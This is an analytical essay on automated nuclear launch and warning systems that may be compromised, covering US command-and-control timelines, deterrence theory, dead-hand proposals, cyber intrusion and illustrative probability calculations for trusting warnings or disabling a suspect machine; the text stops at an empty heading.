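# Automated nuclear launch and defence systems under suspected attack: when to act, when to stop, and how far to trust a machine that may be compromised

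## What the machine has to decide, and how quickly

Nuclear-armed states use satellites, radars and computers to watch for missile attack, and they keep communication links ready to carry an order to fire back. An automated launch or defence system is any part of that apparatus that acts without waiting for a person. These systems range from those that only sort sensor readings to the Soviet Perimeter, a system for retaliating after the leadership is dead. An enemy planning a nuclear strike has strong reason to interfere with any of them first. A machine is compromised if an adversary has altered, or can alter, its hardware, software, data or inputs. Such a machine may miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it should do when its readings indicate an attack but it may be compromised.

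Most of the open literature concerns the United States, which calls its system nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. It consists of the sensors, computers, links and people through which a president orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites estimates of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, supporting the decision, directing the forces and keeping them ready. Directing the forces includes ending an operation and disabling weapons, as well as launching them.

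Positive control ensures that a weapon works when the president properly orders it, and negative control ensures that it does not work otherwise. Officials shorten the pair to "always/never", and Cortino and Murphy acknowledge that the two conflict. Each extra code, lock or second signature closes a route to unauthorised use but adds a part that can break, or a person who may be dead, when a genuine order arrives. In quiet times engineers can provide both kinds of control with good locks and spare links. Once the machine itself is in doubt, they have to favour one. A fail-safe design responds to a fault, lost contact or doubt by not using the weapon, while a fail-deadly design treats lost contact or a destroyed headquarters as grounds for retaliation.

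### From a launch to an order

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs what would follow if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair was a former launch control officer for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and his timings are informed estimates of a sequence that nobody has ever carried out in full. The two most important headquarters in that sequence are NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command, and Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

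| Minutes after the Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the hot exhaust plume and sends the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of STRATCOM explains the threat, the options and their likely death tolls, and recommends a response |
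| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room transmits the launch order, which contains the unlock codes |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
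| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

The first confidence report is based on satellites alone. Radars supply a second, physically different kind of evidence, but they report only after the president has heard the first briefing. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, also allows that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president.

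Published estimates of the president's share of the half hour vary a good deal. Blair's table leaves seven minutes, and The Japan Times (2017) reported an earlier estimate from him of at most ten. Jeffrey Lewis, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, allows two or three minutes at best. Blair's seven minutes overlap with the radar confirmation, so a president who waited for the radars until minute 15 would have two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's estimate. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives a much larger figure of eighteen to twenty-eight minutes, but that includes detection, assessment and briefing as well as the decision. NTI subtracts only the launch process from the half hour, which takes two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles.

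Little time can be saved at the end of the sequence, after the president has decided to launch. According to a 1975 RAND report described by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In Blair's reconstruction, made more than forty years after that report, the first missiles leave their silos about five minutes after the decision.

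An attack from submarines leaves less time to decide. Hays puts the warning of an intercontinental attack at 15 to 30 minutes and that of a submarine-launched one at "only minutes". A missile that took ten minutes to arrive would land at about the time when the president in Blair's account finishes the first briefing and the radars begin to confirm the attack. Blair thinks cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast might escape detection for their whole flight. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required of the Pentagon, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) regard an attack aimed at the national leadership, which would threaten the person who has to decide, as the most worrying case for decision time.

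The half hour is a deadline because of the ICBMs in silos. Chambers and colleagues point out that the United States can detect an attack on its silos but cannot move the missiles out of the way. Bombers can take off, and submarines at sea are very hard to find, which makes submarines the core of the second-strike force, the weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. In Blair's timeline, the submarines start firing only after Russian warheads have begun to explode, and they lose nothing by waiting.

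Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an incoming attack and before any warhead has exploded. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate with what survives, which strategists call riding it out. A document collection at the National Security Archive traces launch on warning to the late 1950s, when it was made possible by the first missile-warning radars, which were expected to give about fifteen minutes' notice. The Carter and Reagan administrations later wrote it into the war plan. Writers use the terms differently. Lewis uses "launch under attack" for a launch before impact, while Hays reserves the phrase for a launch after the first detonations. Chambers and colleagues write "employ before destruction" instead of "launch on warning" or "launch under attack".

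Chambers and colleagues insist that a launch is a possible outcome of this timeline, not the presumed one. They report that successive administrations have kept the option of launching on warning while following a policy of not relying on it. Hays is less sure what American plans would favour, since Washington is deliberately ambiguous about this. The difference matters greatly for the design of a machine, because a system can be allowed to stop when in doubt if the country can ride out an attack.

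### Three causes, one reading

A satellite's observation reaches the software as a set of numbers, and a real attack, an innocent fault or a forged attack can all produce the same set. In 1979 the fault was a test scenario that somebody had loaded into the warning system, and in 1980 it was a failed computer chip. Chambers and colleagues name hackers who inject false data as an additional risk today.

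Silence is just as ambiguous. A headquarters may stop answering because it has been hit, because an intruder has cut its link, or because a plumbing failure has knocked it offline. A fail-deadly machine would have to distinguish that kind of accident from a warhead. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, recalls that two burst water pipes caused serious outages at STRATCOM's own headquarters in the winter of 2010–11.

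Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute obtained a redacted STRATCOM instruction on missile warning from 2011, which is unusually detailed, though newer rules may have replaced it. The instruction divides warning into three tasks. Detection picks out a launch from background such as aurora and solar glare, discrimination separates threatening launches from harmless ones, and notification sends the result to command centres. Each task has an adjustable rate of anomalous reports, and the instruction states that the potential for them "can never be eliminated". Lowering the sensitivity reduces false warnings but raises the chance of missing a real launch. Yet the instruction repeatedly requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous", a standard that Hayes considers misleading, if not delusional.

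The main safeguard is what the military calls dual phenomenology, which requires two independent sources that rely on different physical principles, typically infrared and radar, to show a threat before officers assess it as real. This protects well against accidental faults, because a satellite and a radar are unlikely to fail in matching ways at the same moment, but it protects against an intruder only to the extent that the two data streams are kept separate. Somebody who gains control of the computer that combines the streams can falsify both at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or intruder defeats several supposedly independent safeguards.

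Human analysts also check whether an attack makes sense in the current international situation. This helps most in peacetime, because in a crisis a real attack is more plausible, and a competent forger would presumably choose that moment to fake one. Cortino and Murphy also warn that AI-enabled cyber intrusions could interfere with parts of NC3 in ways that look like the start of an attack on American forces, possibly with a false trail to the wrong country.

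### Acting, waiting, handing over, disabling

A system in this position has four options. It can act, by issuing the warning or, in a more automated design, by firing. It can wait for another sensor and lose minutes. It can hand the decision to a person, which in the United States means the telephone conference that ends with the president. Or it can disable itself by locking, erasing its keys, shutting down or physically destroying itself.

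Warning units already make choices of this sort, and under the 2011 instruction they make them differently depending on the stakes. Units that warn troops of short-range missiles follow a doctrine of "assured" warning, which means they report as fast as possible and accept more false reports, because a needless run to the shelter does little harm. Strategic warning has almost no room for error. In peacetime, an operator in a regional unit must take two separate actions to release a message, which guards against slips, but the site commander may reduce this to one in a crisis, when a mistaken message would do the most harm. Regional and strategic warning also use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, so Hayes worries that one corrupted source could mislead both.

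The instruction also includes a modest form of self-disabling. If a system-level problem makes a regional unit send out false reports, the unit must, if necessary, disable its own ability to send them until somebody has corrected the problem. The unit's crew makes that judgement and other units can cover the gap, whereas a lone automatic launcher would have neither a crew to decide nor other units to cover for it.

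It matters a great deal which of four things is disabled. One is the weapon. Electronic locks known as permissive action links prevent the arming of most American warheads without the right code, and more drastic devices can ruin the weapon altogether, so that neither an intruder nor its owner can use it.

The launch order carries unlock codes, and crews hold other codes to verify that the order is genuine. Erasing these codes leaves the warhead intact but unusable until someone delivers replacements. In a war that lasts minutes, this may have the same effect as destroying the warhead.

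Shutting down the warning computer stops the false reports, but every weapon remains ready to fire, and the people in charge of them now know less. If their plans treat the loss of warning as a sign of attack, switching off a faulty computer could make matters worse.

Hays states that ICBMs cannot be disabled once launched, whereas commanders can recall bombers. Lewis places the point of no return even earlier, at the launch order, writing that the president learns on taking office that there is no way to countermand the order after a false alarm. On Blair's timeline, any remedy for a forged warning has to work before about minute 18, because locking a silo or wiping a computer after that does not stop the missiles that have already left.

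### How much is automatic today

In the American system, machines do most of the early work but, according to open sources, make none of the decisions. Satellites send their data immediately. Software merges the reports, discards duplicates that arrive by slower backup links, and predicts where the missiles will land. People then interpret the data, state their confidence, convene the conference, choose a response and authenticate the order. Hays, writing in January 2026, finds human checks at every critical point, including a rule that two authorised people must act and arrangements that prevent any one person from knowing enough to complete a critical step. He treats the use of AI to combine data from many sensors as a plan for future systems.

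Policy on keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions is firmer than the law. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The phrase usually means only that a system cannot use force until a person decides that it should. Congress followed with Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which says AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", but this is a statement of policy, which is weaker than a ban. Cortino and Murphy find no binding legal rule among nuclear-armed states generally, although Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

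Pressure for more automation comes from inside the nuclear command system. General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told Congress in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Sarah Salem reported in *STRATCOM* that his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described the integration of AI and autonomous systems as part of the current modernisation. None of these sources describes an American machine with authority to launch. But keeping a human in the loop does not by itself protect against a compromised machine. If an intruder has altered the incoming data, the analysts, the general and the president all deliberate over the same false picture, and a faster system gives them less time to notice.

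Outsiders can check only part of this, since the rules for certifying NC3 systems and the details of modern weapon locks are secret. No country has fought a nuclear exchange under any of these designs, so evidence about how they would behave must come from other sources. Deterrence theory can help predict how a calculating enemy would respond to automatic retaliation, given assumptions about what that enemy wants and believes. Decision theory can be used to compute how much to trust a warning, but this requires the odds of attack, fault and forgery, which nobody has measured. Computer security research provides proofs and examples of real break-ins, mostly from machines that control no warheads. Automatic air and missile defences have been used in combat, where a country can survive their mistakes. The records of nuclear false alarms are the closest evidence to a real nuclear attack, but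 they include only alarms that became public, all of which ended without a launch. Experiments can put people and language models through an invented crisis as many times as researchers like, with no real lives at stake.

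## Deterrence theory and the case for automatic retaliation

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Once an attack has come, however, retaliation may serve no purpose, because the threat has already failed and carrying it out would kill millions more people without bringing back the dead. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 2022) explains that strategists in the 1950s came to see a full nuclear exchange as suicidal and therefore irrational, but thought a serious threat of one could be entirely rational. *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) quotes the RAND strategist's view that a president, once his anger had cooled, would realise that he could not undo the damage, and that revenge might make less sense to him than making the best of a bad situation.

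If an enemy expects the survivors in Washington to think again and hold their fire, the threat of retaliation will not deter it. The case for automatic retaliation starts from this problem, because a machine that fires by itself leaves nobody able to reconsider.

### Commitment and chance

The standard theory of such threats comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). Schelling argued that someone who wants to deter an opponent may gain by having fewer options. If a commander burns the bridge behind his army, it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this knows that advancing will mean a fight. Strategists call it commitment when the threatener visibly gives up a choice in advance and leaves the last decision to the other side.

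A promise of certain nuclear war is hard to believe, so Schelling proposed a threat that leaves something to chance. The threatener starts a process that nobody fully controls and that may end in war. Schelling imagined a little black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war each time. The box keeps running until the Russians meet its owner's demands, and the owner has to show them that he cannot stop it. Elsewhere Schelling uses the example of a 1 per cent risk each week. The cumulative risk is about 10 per cent over ten weeks and 41 per cent over a year, so the threat is tolerable only if the enemy can comply quickly.

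Schelling suggests in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is. If the enemy sees no hope that the mechanism's owner will lose his nerve, it has less reason to hold out, so both sides spend less time at risk.

Even without an automated launch system, a crisis can lead to war by chance, because forces go on alert and a false alarm or a panicking officer becomes more likely to start one. Schelling thought this danger might restrain the Soviet Union even if it never expected a deliberate American attack. But the danger restrains an enemy only because it rises when the enemy is aggressive and falls when the enemy backs down. If a launch system is as likely to misfire in calm periods as in a crisis, the risk of misfire gives the enemy no reason to show restraint.

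In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) see a logical problem in this style of bargaining. Leaders who are too terrified to risk nuclear war cannot credibly threaten it, so the theory seems to require them to act irrationally or at random. A machine could provide the randomness, but someone would still have to decide to switch it on.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, the philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978) imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate, and whose enemy would probably find out if it were bluffing. Retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill many millions of innocent people and might produce enough fallout to end the human race. Kavka argues that it can still be right to form the intention to retaliate, because doing so will very probably prevent the attack and harm nobody.

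However, a rational and morally good leader cannot form the intention to retaliate. Someone who rationally intends an act is disposed to do it for reasons they accept, but this leader considers the reasons against retaliating conclusive. Kavka concludes that the leader would have to try to become a worse person. The alternative is to hand control to someone known to be vengeful or to a machine programmed to retaliate automatically.

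A machine removes the psychological obstacle, because a good leader could order it built without ever becoming willing to launch the weapons. It does not settle the moral question, since Kavka's defence of the intention holds only if the risk of doing the evil act is small, and for a machine that risk includes every fault or forged signal that could trigger a launch.

Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, counts Kavka among those who treat whether a threat is justified and whether carrying it out is justified as logically independent questions. Dworkin and David Gauthier hold instead that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification. *Devil's Bargains*, a reply to Kavka, objects on more practical grounds that forming the intention might be too risky, or that there might be better ways to dissuade the enemy. Kavka expects bluffing to be promising in most cases. A government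 could bluff about automation too, by announcing a machine it has not built or by fitting a real one with a hidden off switch.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Kahn imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation to show what was wrong with it. *Air Force Magazine* reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). The device would cost about $10 billion, and its only function would be to destroy all human life. It might sit thousands of feet underground, connected through a computer to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American territory, the computer would set it off. This design is fail-deadly but not launch on warning, because it responds only to actual explosions.

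Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, resistant to accidents and controllable. Apart from possible coding errors, the machine seemed to him an ideal deterrent to direct attack. He rejected it mainly because nobody could control it. If deterrence failed, it would automatically kill too many people, and nobody could intervene. Giving leaders control of the trigger would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that any Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

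He also considered a more ambitious version, which would enforce a published list of acts forbidden to the Soviet Union. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own list, and the first item on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine. He added that many people would regard building such a device as the most provoking act short of an attack.

Daniel Ellsberg, later the author of *The Doomsday Machine*, recalled that in 1961 Kahn was sure neither superpower had built such a system or would build one. The Soviet Union did later deploy Perimeter, but it fell well short of Kahn's machine. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as passing launch authority to a lower-level official, so a person still had to act.

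### How likely retaliation has to be

Kahn believed that a small risk of utter destruction might deter nations better than the certainty of lesser damage. A simple calculation gives an idea of how small the risk can be. Let an attacker gain G if its attack goes unpunished and lose H if the victim retaliates, and let the value of not attacking be zero. If the attacker puts the chance of retaliation at p, the attack is worth (1 − p)G − pH on average. This is negative, and a calculating attacker stays at home, when

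p > G/(G + H).

With G = 1 and H = 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. An attacker who puts the chance of retaliation at 5 per cent expects to gain 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, so it attacks. At 20 per cent it expects to lose 1, so it does not attack. If the harm from retaliation is 99 times the gain, a chance of just over 1 per cent is enough to deter the attack.

So a president who might well hold back can still deter an attack. Against the attacker in this example, a system that retaliates 99 per cent of the time deters no better than a 20 per cent chance of retaliation. Automation prevents an attack only if the enemy would otherwise put the chance of retaliation below the threshold, for instance because it believes it can kill the president and cut the communication links.

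The machine might also fire by mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a yearly 0.2 per cent chance of attack by an enemy who thinks retaliation is unlikely enough to risk, and that the machine would deter every such attack. If an accidental war is as bad as a deliberate one, the machine is worth having only if its yearly risk of accidental launch is below 0.2 per cent.

| Yearly risk of accidental launch | Change in the yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of at least one accidental launch in 40 years |
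|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 points lower | 3.9% |
| 0.2% | none | 7.7% |
| 0.5% | 0.3 points higher | 18.2% |

If the existing human system already deters the enemy, the machine adds no deterrence, and any accident risk it adds makes matters worse. Another drawback, not included in the table, is that some attackers may be impossible to deter, and the machine would then carry out retaliation that a surviving leader might have withheld.

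Kahn asked people to choose between a system that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1 per cent risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. Most chose the vulnerable one. If the 1 per cent were a yearly risk, the chance of an accidental war over forty years would be about one in three.

All this assumes that the enemy expects to be safe if it does nothing, and in a crisis it may not. If it expects to lose W by waiting, the chance of retaliation must exceed (G + W)/(G + H) to deter it. With W = 3, that threshold is 40 per cent instead of 10. Once W reaches 9, the expected loss from waiting equals the loss from retaliation, and no threat of retaliation is sufficient. Kahn reported that experts on the Soviet Union nearly all agreed that the Russians might strike if they felt they were anticipating an American attack. An accident-prone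 automatic system adds to that fear. If the enemy sees one chance in three that the machine will eventually fire on it by mistake, that risk alone makes W about 3.

### Known machines and secret ones

The two main arguments for automatic retaliation differ on whether the enemy must know about the machine. The first is that the machine deters an enemy who knows it exists. The second is that its owners will be calmer, even if they keep it secret, because they no longer need to launch on warning.

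The argument for a known machine is about the enemy's estimate of p. It has some experimental support from Schwartz and Horowitz, who found in a survey that automated nuclear threats seemed more credible to British members of parliament and the public. But the enemy has to believe in the machine. A general can burn a bridge in front of witnesses, but software on a secret computer is hard to display, and the enemy may reasonably suspect a hidden override. Publishing enough detail to remove that suspicion would also help anyone who wanted to break in.

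Automation can make an aggressor's nuclear threats more credible, as well as a defender's. Schwartz and Horowitz imagine that Russia invades Estonia and threatens nuclear use if NATO intervenes. NATO could ordinarily doubt that Moscow would choose its own destruction in a limited war, but automation might make the threat easier to believe. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, likewise expect that some states may automate launch, or threaten to, to coerce others.

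The argument for a secret machine is that it could keep leaders from launching on a false warning. Leaders feel pressure to launch on warning because they fear that they will be dead, or their missiles destroyed, within half an hour. If they trust a machine to retaliate after their deaths, they can wait to see whether any warheads explode. This benefit does not depend on the enemy knowing about the machine, and it could be large if false warnings are the most likely cause of nuclear war.

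Automatic retaliation addresses only some of the fears that push leaders to launch early. A machine that survives the leadership does not protect missiles in silos, so a leader who wants to launch the ICBMs before they are destroyed is under the same time pressure as before. The machine also needs a second-strike force to command, and a country with submarines at sea whose crews can receive a valid order already has most of the reason to wait. A leader who knows that an intruder may have gained access to the machine has little reason to be reassured by it.

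A secret machine also has no deterrent effect. As Gartzke and Lindsay write, "Secret capabilities cannot deter." Suppose the earlier attacker, with G = 1 and H = 9, estimates a 5 per cent chance of retaliation when a hidden machine has made the true chance 99 per cent. It expects to gain 0.5 and attacks, although the attack's true expected value is −8.9. A government could try to get the benefits of both secrecy and deterrence by announcing that the machine exists while hiding how it works, but an enemy that suspects a bluff will want to know exactly those hidden details.

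### An American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the magazine *War on the Rocks* in 2019 that the United States needed a "dead hand" of its own, and they later argued that the need had grown. Schwartz and Horowitz summarize the pair's claim as saying that America must have such a system to deter nuclear attack effectively.

The strongest support for this argument is how little time an attack may allow. A missile from a nearby submarine might land at about the time the president finishes the first briefing. Faster computers can shorten detection and transmission, but they can't speed up the president's thinking or help if the president is dead. An enemy might hope that a strike on the leadership would push the chance of an ordered response below the threshold for deterrence. A machine that carried out responses the president had chosen in advance would remove that hope.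 It would also spare the president a hurried decision on unconfirmed evidence.

The case has strengthened since 2019 because American planners now have to worry about more kinds of attack, with fewer agreed limits on weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz list the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and the growth of China's arsenal from about 600 warheads to a projected 1,500 by 2035. Russia is also developing hypersonic gliders and nuclear-powered cruise missiles designed to get past missile defences.

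American submarines, however, do not have to fire within half an hour. A dead hand would therefore address a narrower problem than it first seems, which is that the submarines may survive with nobody left to send them a valid order. A government could address this without automation by dispersing its successors, hardening its communication links or authorising surviving officers to act under strict conditions. On Schwartz and Horowitz's account, Perimeter itself relied on an official, so designs called "dead hands" differ greatly in how much they leave to a computer.

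Horowitz and colleagues argue that the states most willing to accept risky automation will be those that most doubt their ability to retaliate. The case for automatic retaliation is therefore stronger for a country with a small, exposed arsenal than for the United States. They also warn that automated systems are brittle, meaning they can fail badly in situations their rules don't cover. They judge machine learning too easily deceived to run nuclear operations without human control.

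Jon Lindsay (2019) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* that hackers who got into an automatic retaliation system could remove the deterrent by disconnecting the system's sensors or blocking its commands. They could also trigger the system, either on purpose or through a mistake in their own code. Automation reassures leaders that retaliation would follow even if they died in the first strike, but it also means that an intruder has to defeat only the machine, without having to deceive several people as well.

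The case for the proposal depends on whether a potential attacker puts the chance of American retaliation below the threshold in my example. If the submarines already keep that estimate above the threshold, a dead hand adds a risk of accidents without preventing any attack.

### Intrusions that nobody can announce

A state can reveal a good deal about its nuclear weapons and still deter an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let satellites observe its bases, because an enemy who studied them still could not be sure of stopping every one. Cyber operations, by contrast, rely on flaws that the target has not noticed, and disclosure usually lets the target repair them. Stuxnet, the software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used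 within weeks of its discovery.

A state that has secretly disabled part of an enemy's nuclear command system can use that advantage in war but cannot reveal it beforehand to win concessions. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. It arises because describing the intrusion in enough detail to convince the target also tells the target what to fix, while a vague claim sounds like a bluff.

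A secret intrusion is close to the worst situation possible for an automatic retaliation system. The owner still believes that retaliation is 99 per cent certain and expects the enemy to back down in a crisis, while the enemy, having broken into the machine, puts the chance at 5 per cent and expects to win. Neither has a reason to give way. Their estimates would converge if the owner learned of the intrusion, but the enemy has to keep it secret.

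It might be safer for a government to discover that its system is compromised. Gartzke and Lindsay think it may then realise how weak its position is and seek a settlement. But Stephen Cimbala, whom they quote, fears that leaders who suddenly find holes in their warning system might strike first instead of waiting to ride out an attack.

The attacker needs to be very confident that its intrusion will work. If an untouched machine would certainly retaliate and the intrusion disables it with probability s, the chance of retaliation is 1 − s. With G = 1 and H = 9, attacking is worthwhile only if s is above 90 per cent. Lindsay stresses how hard it is to gain remote access to nuclear command systems and keep covert control of them, so few intruders could justifiably be that confident. But if the attacker fears being struck anyway and W is 3, the threshold drops to 60 per cent. A hidden intrusion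 is therefore most tempting to use in a crisis in which both sides already expect an attack.

Governments have planned to disrupt an enemy's communications before attacking. Gartzke and Lindsay describe an American Cold War programme called Canopy Wing, on which an East German intelligence officer obtained documents. Its purported methods included blocking communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to send false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay consider it unlikely that anyone would have used the programme alone, because the Soviet Union would eventually have restored its communications, but it made sense as preparation for a strike on Soviet nuclear forces.

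This history makes ordinary spying hard to interpret. An intruder who can copy data from a command network may also be able to alter the data or shut the network down, and the victim can see only that someone has got in. James Acton, who studies nuclear policy, has warned that intrusions for espionage can therefore look like preparation for attack. The danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share satellites, ground stations or communication links, which specialists call entanglement. A state at war might attack a shared satellite to stop conventional missiles, and its enemy would also lose part of its nuclear warning. Lindsay notes that this interdependence may also give both sides rational reasons to escalate once a conventional war has begun.

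A designer might try to deter intruders by making the system treat tampering as an attack, but this works only on intruders who know what they have broken into. In theory, a tiny risk of war is enough to deter them. A spy who gains 0.01 and risks losing 9 should stay out if there is even one chance in 900 that the intrusion will start a war. But in an entangled network, a spy looking for conventional war plans, or a criminal looking for money, could set off the response without knowing about the threat.

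### Where the theory runs out

The calculations above assume that the attacker compares gains and losses, which is an unreliable assumption in nuclear war. Arms Control Wonk (2009), a specialist blog, criticised the Cold War literature on escalation, including Kahn's, for relying heavily on rational choice, which might be scarce after the first nuclear explosion. Even a calm attacker acts on its own estimate of p, and outsiders cannot observe that estimate.

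A long peace can't reveal the accident risk either. Schelling compared a government that provokes a crisis and avoids war to someone who survives one round of Russian roulette and learns nothing about how safe the game is. In the table's terms, a machine with a yearly accident risk of 0.2 per cent has a 92 per cent chance of going forty years without an accidental launch. At 0.5 per cent, where the machine does more harm than it prevents, the chance is still 82 per cent.

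## Weighing a warning that may be false or forged

A sensor can be very reliable and still produce mostly false warnings, because nuclear attacks are much rarer than sensor errors. Bayes' theorem is the standard rule for calculating how much new evidence, such as a warning, should change the estimated probability of an attack. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative.

Suppose that the chance of attack on a tense night is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but also gives a false warning on 1 in 1,000 nights without one. Ten million tense nights would include about 1,000 attacks, of which the sensor would detect about 990. It would also give about 9,999 false warnings, so only about 9 per cent of its warnings would be real.

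| Evidence | Real attacks reported | False reports | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors agree | 980 | 10 | 99% |
| Two agree, but one cause falsifies both on 1 night in 10,000 | 980 | 1,010 | 49% |
| Two agree, but one cause falsifies both on 1 night in 1,000 | 980 | 10,009 | 9% |

A second sensor helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first's, but an intruder in the computer that merges their data could remove most of that benefit. If such a common cause falsifies both sensors on 1 night in 1,000, the second sensor adds nothing. Adding more sensors that the same cause can reach does not help either. If the common cause occurs on 1 night in 10,000, a warning from a third sensor would leave the chance of a real attack at 49 per cent.

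Barrett's RAND Corporation study, *False Alarms, True Dangers*, points out that requiring satellites and radars to agree does not screen out errors that arise elsewhere, such as those caused by a faulty computer chip in 1980. People can also misinterpret a missile that both kinds of sensor correctly report. Russia, for example, might mistake an American ICBM carrying a conventional warhead for a nuclear attack.

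The answer therefore depends heavily on how likely a common cause is, which nobody has measured. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a Stanford report, warns that probabilities based on so little evidence may be "fuzzy". In the table, a tenfold change in one of these probabilities reduces the chance of attack from one in two to one in eleven.

A crisis makes both a real attack and a forgery more likely. If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 100, a warning from a single sensor is real 91 per cent of the time. But if the chance that somebody falsifies both sensors also rises to 1 in 100, even a warning from both is real only about 50 per cent of the time.

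### Silence as a signal

An enemy can mislead a warning system without inventing a missile. In *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons Systems*, Unal and Lewis (2018) distinguish data manipulation, which alters genuine information, from spoofing, which creates false information that seems to come from a legitimate source. Jamming, which blocks a channel, may be the easiest of the three for an intruder.

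Suppose an attack would silence a ground station 90 per cent of the time, and ordinary faults silence it on 1 night in 1,000. With the original 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, silence means an attack about 8 per cent of the time. If an intruder also blocks the link on 1 night in 100, that share falls below 1 per cent, because the intruder is then a far more likely cause of silence than an attack.

Cold War practice gave a sensor outage more weight than this. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites Bruce Blair's account of how NORAD judged its evidence. NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and any two were enough for high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so one sensor would be enough. NORAD also worried about sabotage, and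 in a nuclear crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. Together, these rules could have produced a high-confidence report of an attack when no sensor had detected a missile.

Under the 2011 STRATCOM instruction, regional warning units treat silence on their telephone conferences more calmly. According to Hayes, if a participant does not answer, the unit reports "Nothing Heard", continues down the list and normally tries another line. Under the instruction, units should expect some users not to respond, particularly during real events.

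### When a machine should disable itself

Sometimes the owners doubt the machine itself and have to decide whether to leave it running. Let p be the chance that it is compromised, u the chance that a compromised machine does serious wrong, such as launching without cause, before anyone repairs it, and L the loss if it does. If the machine is sound, let a be the chance that the country needs it before engineers have checked it, and D the loss if it is unavailable then.

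Leaving the machine on has an expected cost of p·u·L. Disabling it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·a·D, because the country loses something only if the machine was sound and turned out to be needed. Disabling is therefore better when

p·u·L > (1 − p)·a·D.

If p = 0.2, u = 0.05, a = 0.02 and both losses are 1, the expected loss is 0.010 from leaving the machine on and 0.016 from disabling it, so it should stay on despite a one in five chance that it is compromised. But if submarines at sea could retaliate without it, D might be only 0.1. The expected loss from disabling the machine would then be 0.0016, making that much the better choice.

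The same rule gives the level of suspicion at which the machine should stop:

p > aD/(uL + aD).

With D = 1, the threshold is 29 per cent. With D = 0.1, it is about 4 per cent, so a country with a secure second-strike force can justify switching off a machine on fairly slight suspicion.

Setting D equal to L may overstate the case for carrying on, since retaliation saves few people once deterrence has failed. But the formula also assumes that a compromised machine would be useless to its owner. If the intruder has only copied files, the machine might still work when needed, and disabling it would cause a loss of up to a·D, or 0.020 in the first example.

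The expected losses also change sharply once the machine reports an attack. In the case in the table where two sensors agree and a common cause falsifies both on 1 night in 10,000, the warning has a 49 per cent chance of being real and a 51 per cent chance of being false. If failing to respond to a real attack is as bad as launching without cause, the choice is nearly even. If other forces reduce D to 0.1, the expected loss is 0.51 from firing and about 0.05 from holding fire.

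### An enemy who knows the default

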